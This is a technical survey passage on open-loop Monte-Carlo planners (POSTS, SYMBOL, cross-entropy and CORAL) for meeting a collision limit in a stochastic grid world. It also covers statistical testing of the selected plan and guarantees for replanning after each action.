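The guarantees are much weaker for later steps. Lecarpentier and colleagues bound the chance of recommending a wrong action at each depth, and the bound depends on the minimum number of runs guaranteed to reach that depth. This minimum is a constant times the logarithm of the number at the previous step. If the constant is 1, a million runs guarantee only 14 at the second step and 3 at the third. Lecarpentier and colleagues present this as a worst case, and their analysis builds on the 2006 analysis that Shah and colleagues found incomplete.

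Convergence can also be extremely slow. *Practical Open-Loop Optimistic Planning* (Leurent and Maillard, 2019) cites a result that UCT can need a doubly exponential number of runs (the exponent itself grows exponentially) when the best path is narrow and lies in a branch that otherwise looks poor. Trying all sequences equally often would then be much faster.

Leurent and Maillard improve an alternative, OLOP (Open-Loop Optimistic Planning). OLOP calculates an upper bound on the total reward of each action sequence, repeatedly simulates the sequence with the highest bound, and finally returns the one it simulated most often. Its original bound on a single step's reward was too loose. With 1,000 runs and an average reward of 0.9, the bound stays above 1, the largest possible reward, until an action sequence has 1,382 trials. While the bounds are above 1, they don't distinguish between the sequences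 in a branch, so OLOP samples them uniformly. The new version, KL-OLOP, uses a bound that never exceeds 1, and performed about ten times better in their experiments. A variant of KL-OLOP stores only the explored part of the tree.

OLOP, however, learns from rewards at every step. The grid world gives a result only at the end of the run, so the records for shorter sequences would include how often the search had tried them but not how well they did. KL-OLOP would have to distinguish a million complete plans by their final results.

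### POSTS, a stack that learns from returns

Two years after Stacked Thompson Bandits, Phan and colleagues developed a successor called POSTS (Partially Observable Stacked Thompson Sampling). It keeps one bandit per step but replaces the yes-or-no result with a *return*, a sum of rewards. The bandit for step t receives only the rewards from step t onwards, usually with later rewards weighted less, so an action is not penalized for an earlier collision.

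Returns can take many values, so a Beta distribution no longer fits. POSTS assumes that an action's returns follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and unknown *precision* (one divided by the variance). The belief about both is a *Normal-Gamma distribution*. Suppose an action has n returns with average x̄ and variance σ². With the paper's settings, the belief has four parameters:

- centre m = n x̄ / w
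- weight w = n + 0.01
- shape g = 1 + n/2
- scale b = b₀ + ½(nσ² + 0.01 n x̄² / w)

For each action, the planner draws a precision τ from a Gamma distribution with parameters g and b, then draws a mean from a normal distribution with centre m and variance 1/(wτ). It chooses the action with the highest drawn mean. The starting value of b, b₀, controls early exploration. After one return of 10, the typical spread of the drawn mean is about 26 if b₀ is 1,000 and 145 if b₀ is 32,000. After 100 returns with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the spread is 0.7 for the smaller b₀ and 2.6 for the larger.

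Phan and colleagues compared POSTS with two kinds of tree planner on four benchmarks. POOLTS (Partially Observable Open-Loop Thompson Sampling) uses an open-loop tree in which every node has the same kind of bandit as POSTS. They argue that it should converge to the best plan because Thompson sampling converges to the best choice in an ordinary bandit, but the proof by Shah and colleagues covers a bonus rule, not Thompson sampling. POMCP (Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning) is closed-loop, with separate branches for different observations.

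The benchmarks are *partially observable* MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent receives incomplete or noisy observations instead of the state. In RockSample, a robot collects good rocks and avoids bad ones with an unreliable sensor. In Battleship, the agent must sink five hidden ships. PocMan is a version of the arcade game Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. In the main comparisons, each planner could run 4,096 simulations before every action and look 100 steps ahead. Planning took less than a second per action.

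| Benchmark | States | Actions | Ranking by average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample (11 × 11 and 15 × 15) | 247,808 and 7.4 million | 16 and 20 | POSTS slightly above POOLTS and level with POMCP |
| Battleship | about 10¹² | 100 | POOLTS slightly above POSTS and POMCP |
| PocMan | about 10⁵⁶ | 4 | POMCP clearly first, POOLTS slightly above POSTS |

The rankings summarise tests with several budgets. Phan and colleagues published the scores as graphs. With b₀ at 32,000, POSTS performed about as well as POOLTS in Battleship and PocMan too.

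POSTS never stored more than 100 bandits. With each search limited to fewer than 1,000 nodes, it did best in RockSample and Battleship. In Battleship, the tree planners overtook it only after creating thousands of nodes. With 100 possible actions, a Battleship search tree branches so quickly that a few thousand runs barely explore it. PocMan has only four actions, but its ghosts move at random, which favours POMCP because it can plan different responses to what the agent sees.

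### SYMBOL, a stack that changes height

SYMBOL (Stable Yet Memory Bounded Open-Loop planning), also from 2019, avoids the shifting success rates of a stack by adding bandits one at a time. Phan and colleagues designed it to work as follows:

1. Start with a single bandit for the first step, and choose all later actions at random.
2. After each update, record how much the average return of the chosen action has changed.
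3. When the mean of the last κ changes falls below a threshold ε, treat the bandit as settled and begin training one for the next step.
4. If an earlier bandit becomes unsettled again, stop updating the later ones until it settles.

With κ = 8, a horizon of 100 and 4,096 simulations per action, SYMBOL built 20 to 30 bandits in RockSample for most values of ε, and fewer than 10 in Battleship. In PocMan the number rose quickly with ε. SYMBOL scored higher than POSTS in all four benchmarks when memory was limited. In the smaller RockSample, POSTS needed 100 bandits to match SYMBOL's score with about 20. POSTS seemed to converge too early with more than about 1,000 simulations, while SYMBOL continued to improve. POMCP still scored highest in PocMan, using more than 100 nodes.

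A settled stack can still hold a poor plan. The convergence argument for SYMBOL says that each bandit finds the best action *given how later actions are chosen*, and at first those are random. Consider a different two-step example:

| | Second action L | Second action R |
|---|---|---|
| **First action L** | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| **First action R** | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With a random second action, L succeeds 52.5 percent of the time and R 60 percent, so the first bandit settles on R. The second bandit then learns to choose R as well, after which starting with L would succeed only 10 percent of the time. SYMBOL ends up with (R, R), which succeeds 70 percent of the time, while a tree would find (L, L), which succeeds 95 percent of the time.

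The threshold also needs to be chosen carefully when results are yes or no. The n-th result can change an average between 0 and 1 by at most 1/n, so any action passes a threshold of 0.01 after a little over 100 trials, even if its success rate is still drifting. The value of 6.4 that Phan and colleagues used in their memory tests would have no effect, because no change could be that large.

### Returns and the chance of meeting a requirement

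The POSTS and SYMBOL experiments measured average return over up to 100 episodes per setting. They show that planning with a small stack can earn returns comparable to planning with a much larger tree when the planner chooses a new action after each observation. They do not measure how often a fixed plan meets a safety requirement.

An average return can hide violations, just as an average number of collisions can. In PocMan, a planner loses 100 points and the game ends if it touches a ghost, and it earns 10 points for each food pellet. Ignoring the penalty for time, a planner that dies in every game can have the same average return as one that always survives but eats ten fewer pellets per game.

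The same planners can target a satisfaction probability if the reward is 1 at the end of a successful run and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected return then equals the satisfaction probability. But every action the simulator carries out in a run would receive the same return, so POSTS would lose its advantage in assigning credit. It would be close to Stacked Thompson Bandits with a different belief. POSTS would still have the small advantage of not updating the bandits for steps after a run has ended.

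The prior would also need to change. After 80 successes in 100 runs, a Beta belief about an action's success rate has a standard deviation of 0.04. After the same runs, the Normal-Gamma belief with b₀ = 1,000 has a spread of 0.44, which is too wide to distinguish an action that succeeds 95 percent of the time from one that succeeds 80 percent of the time.

### Cross-entropy planning

*Cross-entropy planning* improves a batch of plans at a time. It starts with a probability distribution over plans and repeats three steps: sample plans from it, keep the best-scoring ones (the *elite*), and refit the distribution to them. Weinstein and Littman (2013) used it in *Open-Loop Planning in Large-Scale Stochastic Domains* to make simulated humanoids walk, replanning after each action.

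In their 2017 paper, Belzner and Gabor remark that this planner is not applicable to discrete domains. It may be true of that particular planner, but it is not a limit of the cross-entropy method. For continuous actions, such as the force at a joint, a programmer can fit a normal distribution. For the four moves of the grid world, a *categorical* distribution does the same job, with one probability for each action at each step:

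new probability of action a at step i = share of elite plans with a at step i

This takes 40 probabilities for ten steps. A programmer can mix in some of the old distribution so that no action disappears too early. Earlier work also used cross-entropy for discrete choices. In work submitted in 2008, Vlassis and co-authors described it as a method for combinatorial optimisation and used it to plan for teams of agents. Buşoniu, Ernst and colleagues used it to choose a policy's discrete action in each region of a continuous state space.

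Random failures cause a more serious difficulty because they make scores noisy. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) shows that keeping a fixed percentage of the best scores then favours plans that do well in their luckiest runs, rather than maximising the average score. Suppose a batch of 100 contains 50 copies of plan A, which always leads to one collision, and 50 of plan B, which leads to none in 20 percent of runs and five in the rest. If the planner runs each copy once and keeps the ten with the fewest collisions, it will typically keep ten lucky copies of B, even though B exceeds the limit of two collisions in 80 percent of runs and A never does.

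Scoring each run by whether it meets the requirement removes this error. About 50 copies of A and 10 of B succeed, so if the planner keeps all the successes, A's share rises from 50 to 83 percent. However, this rule is slow to separate good plans from slightly better ones. Starting from equal shares, a plan with a satisfaction probability of 0.99 would need more than 110 rounds to reach a 99 percent share against one with 0.95. Running each plan several times per round and ranking the averages would speed this up. Goschin and colleagues also give a corrected variant, Proportional CE.

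Fitting each step separately exposes the planner to the same trap as the stack. In the original two-step example, both move towards (R, R) if the probability of R is above about 0.55 at both steps. Large batches make the planner less dependent on luck, however. With 1,000 random plans in the first round, about 54 percent of the successes start with L, and a shift to the wrong side is very unlikely, whereas a single run can cause one in the stack.

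A programmer can also let each action's probability depend on the previous action. For ten steps, this requires 4 + 9 × 16 = 148 probabilities, still far fewer than the full tree. This is enough to represent "left twice or right twice", but it would not capture dependencies between actions further apart.

### Counterfactual open-loop planning

*Counterfactual Online Learning for Open-Loop Monte-Carlo Planning* (Phan, Chan and Koenig, 2025) presents CORAL, a planner meant to keep the small size of an open-loop tree while recovering some of the information such a tree discards. CORAL needs a rule that lists *preferred actions* for each simulated state. In the grid world, this rule could list the moves that do not lead straight into an obstacle.

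The search has two phases. In the first, each node learns which preferred actions lead to high returns. In the second, the planner works out which preferred action it would choose in the current simulated state, called the *intent*. It then uses a separate bandit for that intent to choose the action it actually simulates, which may differ from the intent. The method is "counterfactual" because it estimates what would happen if the agent took one action when it was inclined to take another.

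The intent carries information about the state. After "right, up, up" on the earlier map, the agent may be at (1, 2), where moving right is safe, or at (1, 1), where moving right leads into an obstacle. An ordinary open-loop tree averages the results from the two cases. If the preferred actions lead to different intents, CORAL keeps those results separate without storing the states.

As a result, CORAL's estimates describe a kind of policy rather than a fixed plan, despite the "open-loop" in its name. Its choices during the simulation can vary with the simulated state. It returns only the next action, and the agent then plans again. An agent that had to commit to ten moves in advance could not rely on these estimates.

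Phan and colleagues tested CORAL on PocMan, two sizes of RockSample, and Tag, in which the agent chases a target it cannot see until they share a cell. They averaged each result over 100 random instances, with budgets of up to 65,536 simulations per action. Above about 1,000 simulations, CORAL was always among the best open-loop planners, and it eventually performed about as well as POMCP and two other closed-loop planners while building much smaller trees. It needs at least two bandits per node, where an ordinary open-loop tree has one. CORAL generally did worse without useful preferred actions, so part of its success comes from human knowledge about the task.

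In the experiment, the stack-based planner POSTS also came last in every scenario, including both sizes of RockSample, where it had slightly beaten the open-loop tree in 2019. Its lack of preferred actions does not explain this, because one of the trees that beat it had none either. Larger budgets may be part of the reason, since a tree can use extra runs to fill in more branches, while POSTS tends to settle early. The comparison did not include SYMBOL. A stack may still be the practical choice for a device that can store only a hundred bandits, but the 2025 results give little reason to prefer one when memory is plentiful.

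### Searching with temporal formulas

All these planners maximise a numerical score. The planner of Abdelwahed and colleagues, introduced earlier for its deterministic simulator, looks for several different plans that reach the same goal. During the search, it uses temporal logic formulas to define what counts as different. For example, "not b until a" means that the agent achieves a before b.

The planner explores action sequences in order of length. It continues a sequence only if the latest state is unvisited and makes a new combination of facts true, and the sequence does not repeat a behaviour from an earlier plan. When it finds a plan, it adds that plan's formula to the forbidden behaviours and searches again.

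The method depends on each sequence having a single outcome. If actions can fail, the same moves may lead to a new state in one run and one already seen in the next. To use this search for the collision limit, a programmer would have to replace each yes-or-no check with an estimate from many runs and decide how low an estimate must be before the planner discards a sequence.

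## Testing the plan that the search selects

After a search selects a plan that looks promising, an engineer needs to know how often it will succeed. None of the numbers from the search is a reliable estimate of that plan's satisfaction probability.

### What the search's counts measure

Each count in Stacked Thompson Bandits (STB) pools the results of many plans, and the mixture changes as the search learns. In the two-step example, going left twice, (L, L), succeeds 95 percent of the time. Suppose STB starts with L in 100 runs while the second bandit still picks L and R equally often, and in another 100 after the second bandit has settled on L. The first group succeeds about 52.5 percent of the time and the second 95 percent, so the recorded success rate of L is about 0.74. After 800 more runs it is 0.91. Both figures underestimate the success rate of (L, L), which stayed the same throughout.

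They can also be too high. In the earlier example with three runs, the planner returned (L, R) with a mean of 2/3 at both steps, although that plan succeeds only 10 percent of the time. Multiplying the means across steps doesn't give a useful estimate either, because each mean already describes the success of whole runs. For example, if ten selected actions each have a mean of 0.9, the product is 0.35, but this is not the plan's chance of success.

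Belzner and Gabor acknowledge that STB cannot quantify a plan's satisfaction probability, because it simulates each plan it draws only once and the bandits' distributions change during the search. Statistical model checking can estimate this probability for a fixed plan, but it does not find plans. Belzner and Gabor suggest combining the two methods but did not do so in the 2017 paper.

Belzner and Wirsing (2020) later built such a combination for policies in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*. They interrupted the learning every 1,000 episodes, froze the current policy and checked it on up to 1,000 separate episodes. In one task, an agent had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. The learner's running record still included failures from its poor early policies, so at first it gave less confidence in the policy than the separate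 checks did. Belzner and Wirsing warn that estimates made during learning need careful interpretation, because the policy keeps changing and the estimates influence the changes; checks of a frozen policy do not have this problem.

### Selection bias

A planner that keeps separate results for each plan avoids the mixing but has another problem, *selection bias*. As in the random-search baseline example, if 1,000 plans all have a true probability of 0.9 and the planner runs each one 1,000 times, the highest estimate will be about 0.93. Each estimate is correct on average, but the planner chooses the plan that was luckiest in its runs. The usual 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval for 930 successes in 1,000 runs is 0.912 to 0.945, which excludes the true value of 0.9.

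More runs per plan reduce the bias. The highest estimate would be about 0.98 with 100 runs per plan and 0.91 with 10,000. The number of plans matters less. With 1,000 runs per plan, the highest estimate would be about 0.915 for ten plans and 0.94 for a million.

The bias occurs even when the plans are not equally good. The estimate for the truly best plan is correct on average, and the highest estimate is never below it. On average, the highest estimate is therefore at least the best plan's true probability, which the chosen plan's true probability cannot exceed. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same result from Jensen's inequality. Smith and Winkler named the effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) recounts. The effect is weak when one plan is far ahead, because random error rarely changes which plan is chosen, and strong when many plans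 are nearly equal, as they may be late in a search.

Picking the plan with the highest estimate can still be sensible, but the engineer should not report that estimate as the plan's probability. New runs of the chosen plan give an unbiased estimate, because the planner made its choice before seeing them. In the example, an estimate from 1,000 new runs would average 0.9.

The alternative is to make all the estimates reliable at once with the union bound, which takes many more runs. D'Argenio and colleagues compare the two methods for an experiment repeated a million times, where only the most extreme result is kept. Testing that one result again takes n new runs. They say the union bound requires a million times n runs for every repetition, but this is a mistake. As the earlier calculation for a million plans showed, each repetition needs less than five times n. Their conclusion still holds,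 because the union bound adds about 3.7 million times n runs in total.

A simulator can produce new runs given more computing time, but new data is harder to get in some other settings. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) concludes that policies learned from a fixed data set can currently be evaluated with confidence only by holding back a large portion of the data, which is often impractical.

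### Freezing a plan and testing it

A planner can combine search and testing as follows:

1. Search with any method, and keep whatever records help the search.
2. Freeze one complete plan.
3. Before making any test runs, fix their number, the threshold θ and the permitted chance of wrongly accepting a plan below θ.
4. Run the frozen plan that many times with new random numbers, and count the successes.
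5. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the plan's satisfaction probability. Accept the plan if the bound is at least θ. Otherwise, resume the search.

The new random numbers matter because a simulator that starts from the same seed, the number that determines its random sequence, can repeat runs that influenced the choice of plan.

To decide whether to accept a plan, the engineer needs only the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, since an underestimate cannot lead to accepting an unsafe plan. The whole error allowance can therefore go to that end. Take the plan traced in earlier sections, whose exact probability is 0.9415 at a failure rate of 0.1. Suppose the engineer sets θ to 0.9, allows a 5 percent chance of false acceptance, and makes 1,000 test runs, of which 940 succeed. The lower bound is the value of μ at which 940 or more successes would have a 5 percent probability. That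 value is 0.926, so the engineer accepts the plan.

The engineer can also work out the pass mark in advance. It is 916 successes, because a plan with μ = 0.9 has a 4.9 percent probability of getting 916 or more and a 6.1 percent probability of getting 915 or more.

| True probability of the plan | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.4% |
| 0.90 | 4.9% |
| 0.91 | 27% |
| 0.92 | 70% |
| 0.93 | 96% |

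A plan at 0.91 meets the requirement but usually fails the test. Failing therefore does not show that a plan is unsafe.

The order in which results arrive can introduce another bias. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014) point out in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that successful and unsuccessful runs usually take different amounts of time. In the grid world, a run can stop at its third collision, so violations tend to finish sooner. If several computers share the test and the engineer counts the first 1,000 results to arrive, violations will be too common among them. If runs could satisfy the requirement early, counting the first results would favour successes and could let an unsafe plan pass. The engineer can avoid this bias by deciding beforehand which runs count and waiting for all of them.

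An agent also needs a fallback if no plan passes in time. *SNPL* (2025), a method for learning policies that must not worsen specified outcomes, returns to an existing baseline policy when its test fails. In the grid world at a failure rate of 0.1, the baseline could be the earlier plan of ten "down" moves, which succeeds at least 93 percent of the time.

### Testing one candidate after another

Resuming the search after a failed test creates a new risk. Suppose that the search proposes twenty plans in turn, all just below the threshold, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

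1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Each test is sound and uses new runs, but the procedure as a whole accepts an unsafe plan 64 percent of the time. The risk depends on how close the candidates are to the threshold. With the test above, twenty plans at 0.89 would produce a false acceptance only 7 to 8 percent of the time.

Henriques, Martins and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes*, use a similar loop for a different purpose, to look for a policy that makes some bad behaviour too likely. Their algorithm tests the policy it finds and can start again if the test does not confirm the problem. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2013), in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, object that the repeated tests will eventually produce a wrong answer. If the test is not corrected for the number of candidates, an error becomes practically certain with enough of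 them, and the highest estimate tends to 1 whatever the true probabilities are.

If the engineer fixes the maximum number of tests in advance, each test can have an equal share of the allowance. For twenty tests and a total of 0.05, the share is 0.0025, which raises the pass mark from 916 to 927 out of 1,000. Legay and colleagues use the slightly larger share from the Šidák correction, which gives the same pass mark. The traced plan would still pass more than 97 percent of the time, but a plan at 0.93 would pass 67 percent of the time instead of 96 percent.

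Often the number of tests is unknown because the search continues until something passes. D'Argenio and colleagues deal with this in their paper on multi-objective checking, which tests policies in successive batches. The i-th batch receives the share

(1 − f)ⁱ⁻¹ × f × α

where α is the total allowance and f is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. The first batch uses a fraction f of the allowance, the second uses the same fraction of what remains, and so on. The shares never add up to more than α, however many batches follow. Within a batch, all candidates receive equal parts. In a search that tests one plan at a time, each batch is a single plan. The table gives the pass marks for α = 0.05, θ = 0.9 and 1,000 runs per test.

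| Test | Share, f = 0.5 | Pass mark | Share, f = 0.1 | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 919 | 0.005 | 925 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 922 | 0.0045 | 925 |
| 3 | 0.00625 | 924 | 0.0041 | 925 |
| 5 | 0.0016 | 928 | 0.0033 | 926 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 936 | 0.0019 | 927 |
| 20 | 0.00000005 | 948 | 0.0007 | 930 |

A large f suits a search whose first or second candidate will probably pass. Reducing f makes the first test harder to pass but keeps later tests usable. D'Argenio and colleagues fix the margin of error instead of the number of runs, so their later candidates need more runs rather than a higher score to pass. They find the same trade-off, in that a large f gets through more candidates at first but more cautious settings later overtake it.

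The planner can add the results of a failed test to the search's records, because the next test will use new runs. But if the search returns to the same plan, the engineer must not apply the same pass mark to the plan's old and new test runs combined, since that would be another case of extending an experiment because the first result was disappointing.

Another approach is to freeze a shortlist and test all of it together. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) does this for rules that recommend clinical actions, using one-sided Clopper–Pearson tests and giving each rule an equal share of the allowance. Because the bounds hold for every rule on the list at once, the user can choose any rule that passes, even using the test data to decide. Adding new candidates after a failure requires a new argument that the method is valid. Reserving part of the allowance for later batches, each tested with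 new runs, provides one.

### Dividing the runs between search and test

Every run spent on the test is one fewer for the search. How many the test needs depends mainly on how far the plan is above the threshold. These are approximate numbers for θ = 0.9, with a 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting a plan at the threshold and a 95 percent chance of passing the plan in question:

| True probability of the plan | Test runs |
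|---|---|
| 0.91 | 9,300 |
| 0.92 | 2,200 |
| 0.93 | 930 |
| 0.95 | 290 |

A better search therefore reduces the number of test runs needed. Improving a plan from 0.92 to 0.93 saves about 1,300 test runs, so up to that many extra search runs can be added without increasing the total, provided they bring the improvement. If the search has stalled at 0.92, extra runs are more useful in the test.

The engineer does not know the plan's true probability before testing it, but can choose a target probability at which a plan should be able to pass. With a target of 0.93 and a budget of 10,000 runs, one reasonable division is 7,000 runs for the search and 3,000 for up to three tests. With f = 0.5, a plan whose true probability is 0.93 would pass about 92 percent of the time if it were tested first and 79 percent if it were tested third.

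Published work divides runs or data between search and testing differently depending on the task. In the multi-objective paper, D'Argenio and colleagues use about a million runs each for the search and the final evaluation. Their evaluation covers a whole set of policies that trade one objective against another, so it needs far more runs than a test of one plan. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) uses 583 patient records, 5 percent of the total, to choose its hypotheses and the other 11,094 to test them. Choosing hypotheses is a small preliminary step in that study, whereas searching among a million plans is most of the work.

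The engineer may use some of the search budget to choose among several finished candidates, such as the plans from an ensemble of STB planners. The method in *Smart Sampling* gives each round the same number of runs and drops the worse half of the candidates after each round. With 1,600 runs per round, sixteen plans would get 100 runs each, then the best eight would get 200 each, and so on until one plan gets all 1,600. The five rounds take 8,000 runs, compared with 25,600 for giving every plan 1,600. Each round uses new runs, so the last round can also serve as the final test if the engineer has fixed its size and pass mark in advance.

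For tests against a threshold, D'Argenio and colleagues recommend in the same 2014 paper starting with a small number of runs, such as 1,000 per round, and repeating the procedure with ten times as many if the result is inconclusive. This saves runs on easy problems. But each repetition adds another chance of a false acceptance, so it needs its own share of the error allowance.

### What a pass means

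A pass supports the claim that this plan, from this starting state and over this horizon, meets the threshold in the simulator. The stated confidence describes the test procedure, so with an allowance of 5 percent, a plan below the threshold has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The share of accepted plans that are below the threshold can be larger. Suppose 100 separate searches each propose one plan, and 80 of these are just below the 0.9 threshold while 20 are at 0.93. With the pass mark of 916, about 4 of the 80 and 19 of the 20 will pass, so roughly one accepted plan in six does not meet the threshold. A search that proposes fewer plans below the threshold reduces this share.

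A plan that passes the test is not necessarily the best available. Legay and colleagues stress that their confidence applies to the estimates and not to optimality, and in 2013 they called confidence in optimality an open problem. D'Argenio and colleagues add, in the multi-objective paper, that ruling out a better candidate would require knowing how likely the search was to find the best one, which is about as hard as solving the original problem. Because a search can miss good candidates, a long series of failed tests does not prove that no acceptable plan exists. In the small grid world, the engineer can stop searching if the upper limit from backward induction is below 0.9, because then no acceptable plan exists.

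## Replanning after each action

A test on new runs can certify a plan that the agent will carry out blind. Most robots are not blind, and after each move they can find out where they are and how many collisions they have had. *Online planning* uses this information by planning again before every action. Belzner and Gabor (2017), in *Scalable Multiagent Coordination with Distributed Online Open Loop Planning*, describe it as a fast planning loop inside a slow execution loop. In the grid world, the two loops work like this:

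1. Observe the agent's cell, the number of collisions so far and the number of moves left.
2. Draw a plan for the remaining moves, simulate it and update the search's records. Repeat this many times, until the time or the budget of runs is used up.
3. Execute the first action of the best plan found, and discard the rest.
4. Return to step 1 unless no moves are left.

Any of the earlier planners can do the search in step 2, and POSTS and SYMBOL both ran inside such a loop in their experiments. The search also gets smaller with each move, so that with four moves left there are 256 plans instead of a million. *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains* (2013) gives another reason to alternate between searching and acting. If the agent doesn't observe the outcome of its last action, the search for the next one has to allow for every possible outcome.

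### What a fixed plan loses

Suppose an agent's first move takes it to place A with probability 0.7 and to place B with probability 0.3. The only safe second move is "left" at A and "right" at B. A fixed plan specifies the second move in advance, so it succeeds with probability 0.7 if that move is "left" and 0.3 if it is "right". The best fixed plan therefore has a satisfaction probability of 0.7. If the agent instead observes its location before choosing the second move, the satisfaction probability is 1.

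The plan traced in earlier sections loses probability in the same way. It begins with "right" and "up" and has a satisfaction probability of 0.9415 at a failure rate of 0.1. The table shows where the agent can be after two moves and how likely the plan's remaining eight moves are to meet the requirement from each position.

| Cell after two moves | Probability | Chance that the rest of the plan succeeds |
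|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.81 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.09 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| (0, 0) | 0.01 | 1 |

All of the plan's risk comes from the second move failing after the first has worked. An agent that notices it is at (1, 0) can drop the old plan and choose "down" eight times, which never causes a collision because that column has no obstacles. Replanning at this one point raises the satisfaction probability from 0.9415 to 1.

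### Switching only to a better plan

Replanning does not always help, because a new search may return a worse plan than the one the agent already has. The agent can avoid this by keeping the rest of its old plan unless the search finds one with a higher probability of success from the current state. If it knows these probabilities exactly, replanning can never lower its probability of success.

To prove this, let V(s, π) be the probability that the whole run meets the requirement when the agent is in state s and follows plan π from there. The state includes the collision count and the number of moves left. Let a be the first action of π, and π′ the rest of it. Then

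V(s, π) = Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) × V(s′, π′)

A move can raise or lower the probability of success by chance, but the average over its possible outcomes equals the probability before the move. In the table above, 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.35 gives the original 0.94. The agent then either keeps π′ or switches to a plan with a higher V in the state it has reached, so the average is at least V(s, π). The same holds at every later move, so the average after the tenth move is at least the probability at the start. By then V is 1 for a run that met the requirement and 0 for one that did not, so its average is the agent's actual probability of meeting the requirement.

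Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, prove a more general version for policies. If each new policy is at least γ times as likely to succeed as the policy it replaces, and the agent replans nine times, the final probability of success is at least γ⁹ times the original. This lets an agent give up some safety for another aim, such as saving fuel. Starting from 0.9415 with a required probability of 0.9, each new policy could be about 0.5 percent less likely to succeed than the one before. If each were 1 percent less likely, the guaranteed probability would fall to 0.86.

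The result also applies to plans certified by the final test of the previous section. If an engineer has certified a plan with a lower bound of 0.926, an agent that starts with that plan and switches only to better ones keeps the bound. The two loops as Belzner and Gabor describe them do not guarantee this, because the agent executes the plan ranked highest in the latest search without comparing it with the old one.

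A guarantee made at the start does not hold from every later state. An agent that starts with a plan whose satisfaction probability is 0.9415 can find itself at (1, 0) with a plan at 0.35, and on a harder map there might be no plan that reaches 0.9 from there. If every new plan had to reach 0.9, the agent would then have no plan it was allowed to follow. Under Wang and Gros's rule, the agent can always keep its old plan. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) instead relaxes the requirement by the smallest amount that makes the problem solvable again. *PRO-SPECT* (2026), a planner for a drone working with a ground vehicle, uses the success probabilities of the later parts of the mission to recalculate how much risk is allowed in the next part, so that the limit for the whole mission still holds.

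### When the probabilities are estimates

A simulation-based planner has only estimates of V. Suppose that every estimate is within ε of the truth, and that the agent switches only if the new plan's estimate is higher by at least a margin η. The new plan's estimate may be too high by ε and the old plan's too low by ε, so a switch can lower the true probability by at most

2ε − η

*Amortized Feedback Planning* (Huh, 2026) derives this bound for expected costs. With ε = 0.05 and no margin, each switch could lose up to 0.1, so nine switches could lose up to 0.9, which makes the guarantee worthless. A margin of 0.1 removes the loss, but the agent may then miss improvements smaller than 0.2.

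The estimates also have to be within ε of the true probabilities at every replanning step. Nine comparisons of two plans need eighteen estimates. By the union bound, 1,316 runs per estimate (23,688 in total) keep all eighteen within 0.05 with a probability of at least 95 percent. With the margin of 0.1, replanning can then lower the satisfaction probability by at most 0.05, because the chance that any estimate has a larger error is at most 5 percent. This calculation requires new runs for each comparison. If the agent reuses the runs from the search that chose the new plan, selection bias tends to make that plan's estimate too high, which favours switching.

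Simulating two plans with the same random numbers can make their comparison more precise, because a lucky or unlucky draw often affects both. Huh's method does this when it decides whether to replace an action, using runs separate from those used to propose the replacement. It accepts any replacement with a lower estimated cost, however small the difference.

### What a score for fixed plans misses

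An agent that replans after every move behaves like a policy, but its search may still score each first move by the best fixed plan that follows it. Such a search does not account for the agent's ability to look again after moving. In the example with places A and B, suppose the agent has a second option for its first move, a detour that succeeds 75 percent of the time whatever the agent does next.

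| First move | Best fixed plan | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Towards A or B | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Detour | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The replanner compares 0.75 with 0.70 and takes the detour. If it had gone towards A or B, it would have seen where it was, replanned and succeeded every time.

The proof above still holds, because it compares the agent with its original *plan*. Suppose the agent starts with the plan whose guaranteed probability is 0.70 and switches to the detour. The switch obeys the rule and raises the guaranteed probability to 0.75. But if the agent had kept the first plan for one move and then replanned, it would have succeeded every time, so the switch lowers its actual satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.75. The gap can be larger when there are four equally likely places that each require a different move. The best fixed plan then succeeds with probability 0.25, so a replanner would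 choose a detour that succeeds with probability 0.26 over a first move that would let it succeed every time.

Huh measured the effect in a simulated docking task with twelve decisions. The controller can spend power on a sensor to get a more accurate reading of its position. A planner that optimises fixed sequences gives this reading no value, because later actions in the sequence cannot respond to it, so it never spends power on the sensor. It docked successfully 35.6 percent of the time, even though it replanned after every observation. A planner that optimised rules for responding to later observations succeeded 82.4 percent of the time. When the sensor was noisier in the second half of the task, the success rates were about 26 and 50 percent. A solver that found a valid solution in all 98,304 calls did no better with fixed sequences, so poor optimisation was not the cause of their lower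 success rate.

In Huh's other tasks, where getting information carried no penalty, fixed sequences did much better. In a task about steering with thrusters, they scored within about half a percent of the responsive planner. With a robot arm, they reached the target 66 percent of the time, as often as that planner did. Small disturbances also limit the loss. *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control* (2020) analyzes agents that repeatedly plan as if there were no noise. Under its conditions, their loss compared with the best policy shrinks with the fourth power of the noise, so halving the noise divides the loss by about 16. But a move that sends a robot in the opposite direction is a large disturbance, and the grid world can contain choices like the one between the detour and the two places.

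### Carrying the requirement forward

The requirement in the grid world covers ten moves in total, so after each move the planner has to carry over the collision count and shorten the horizon by one. If it skips either step, the simulations check a different requirement.

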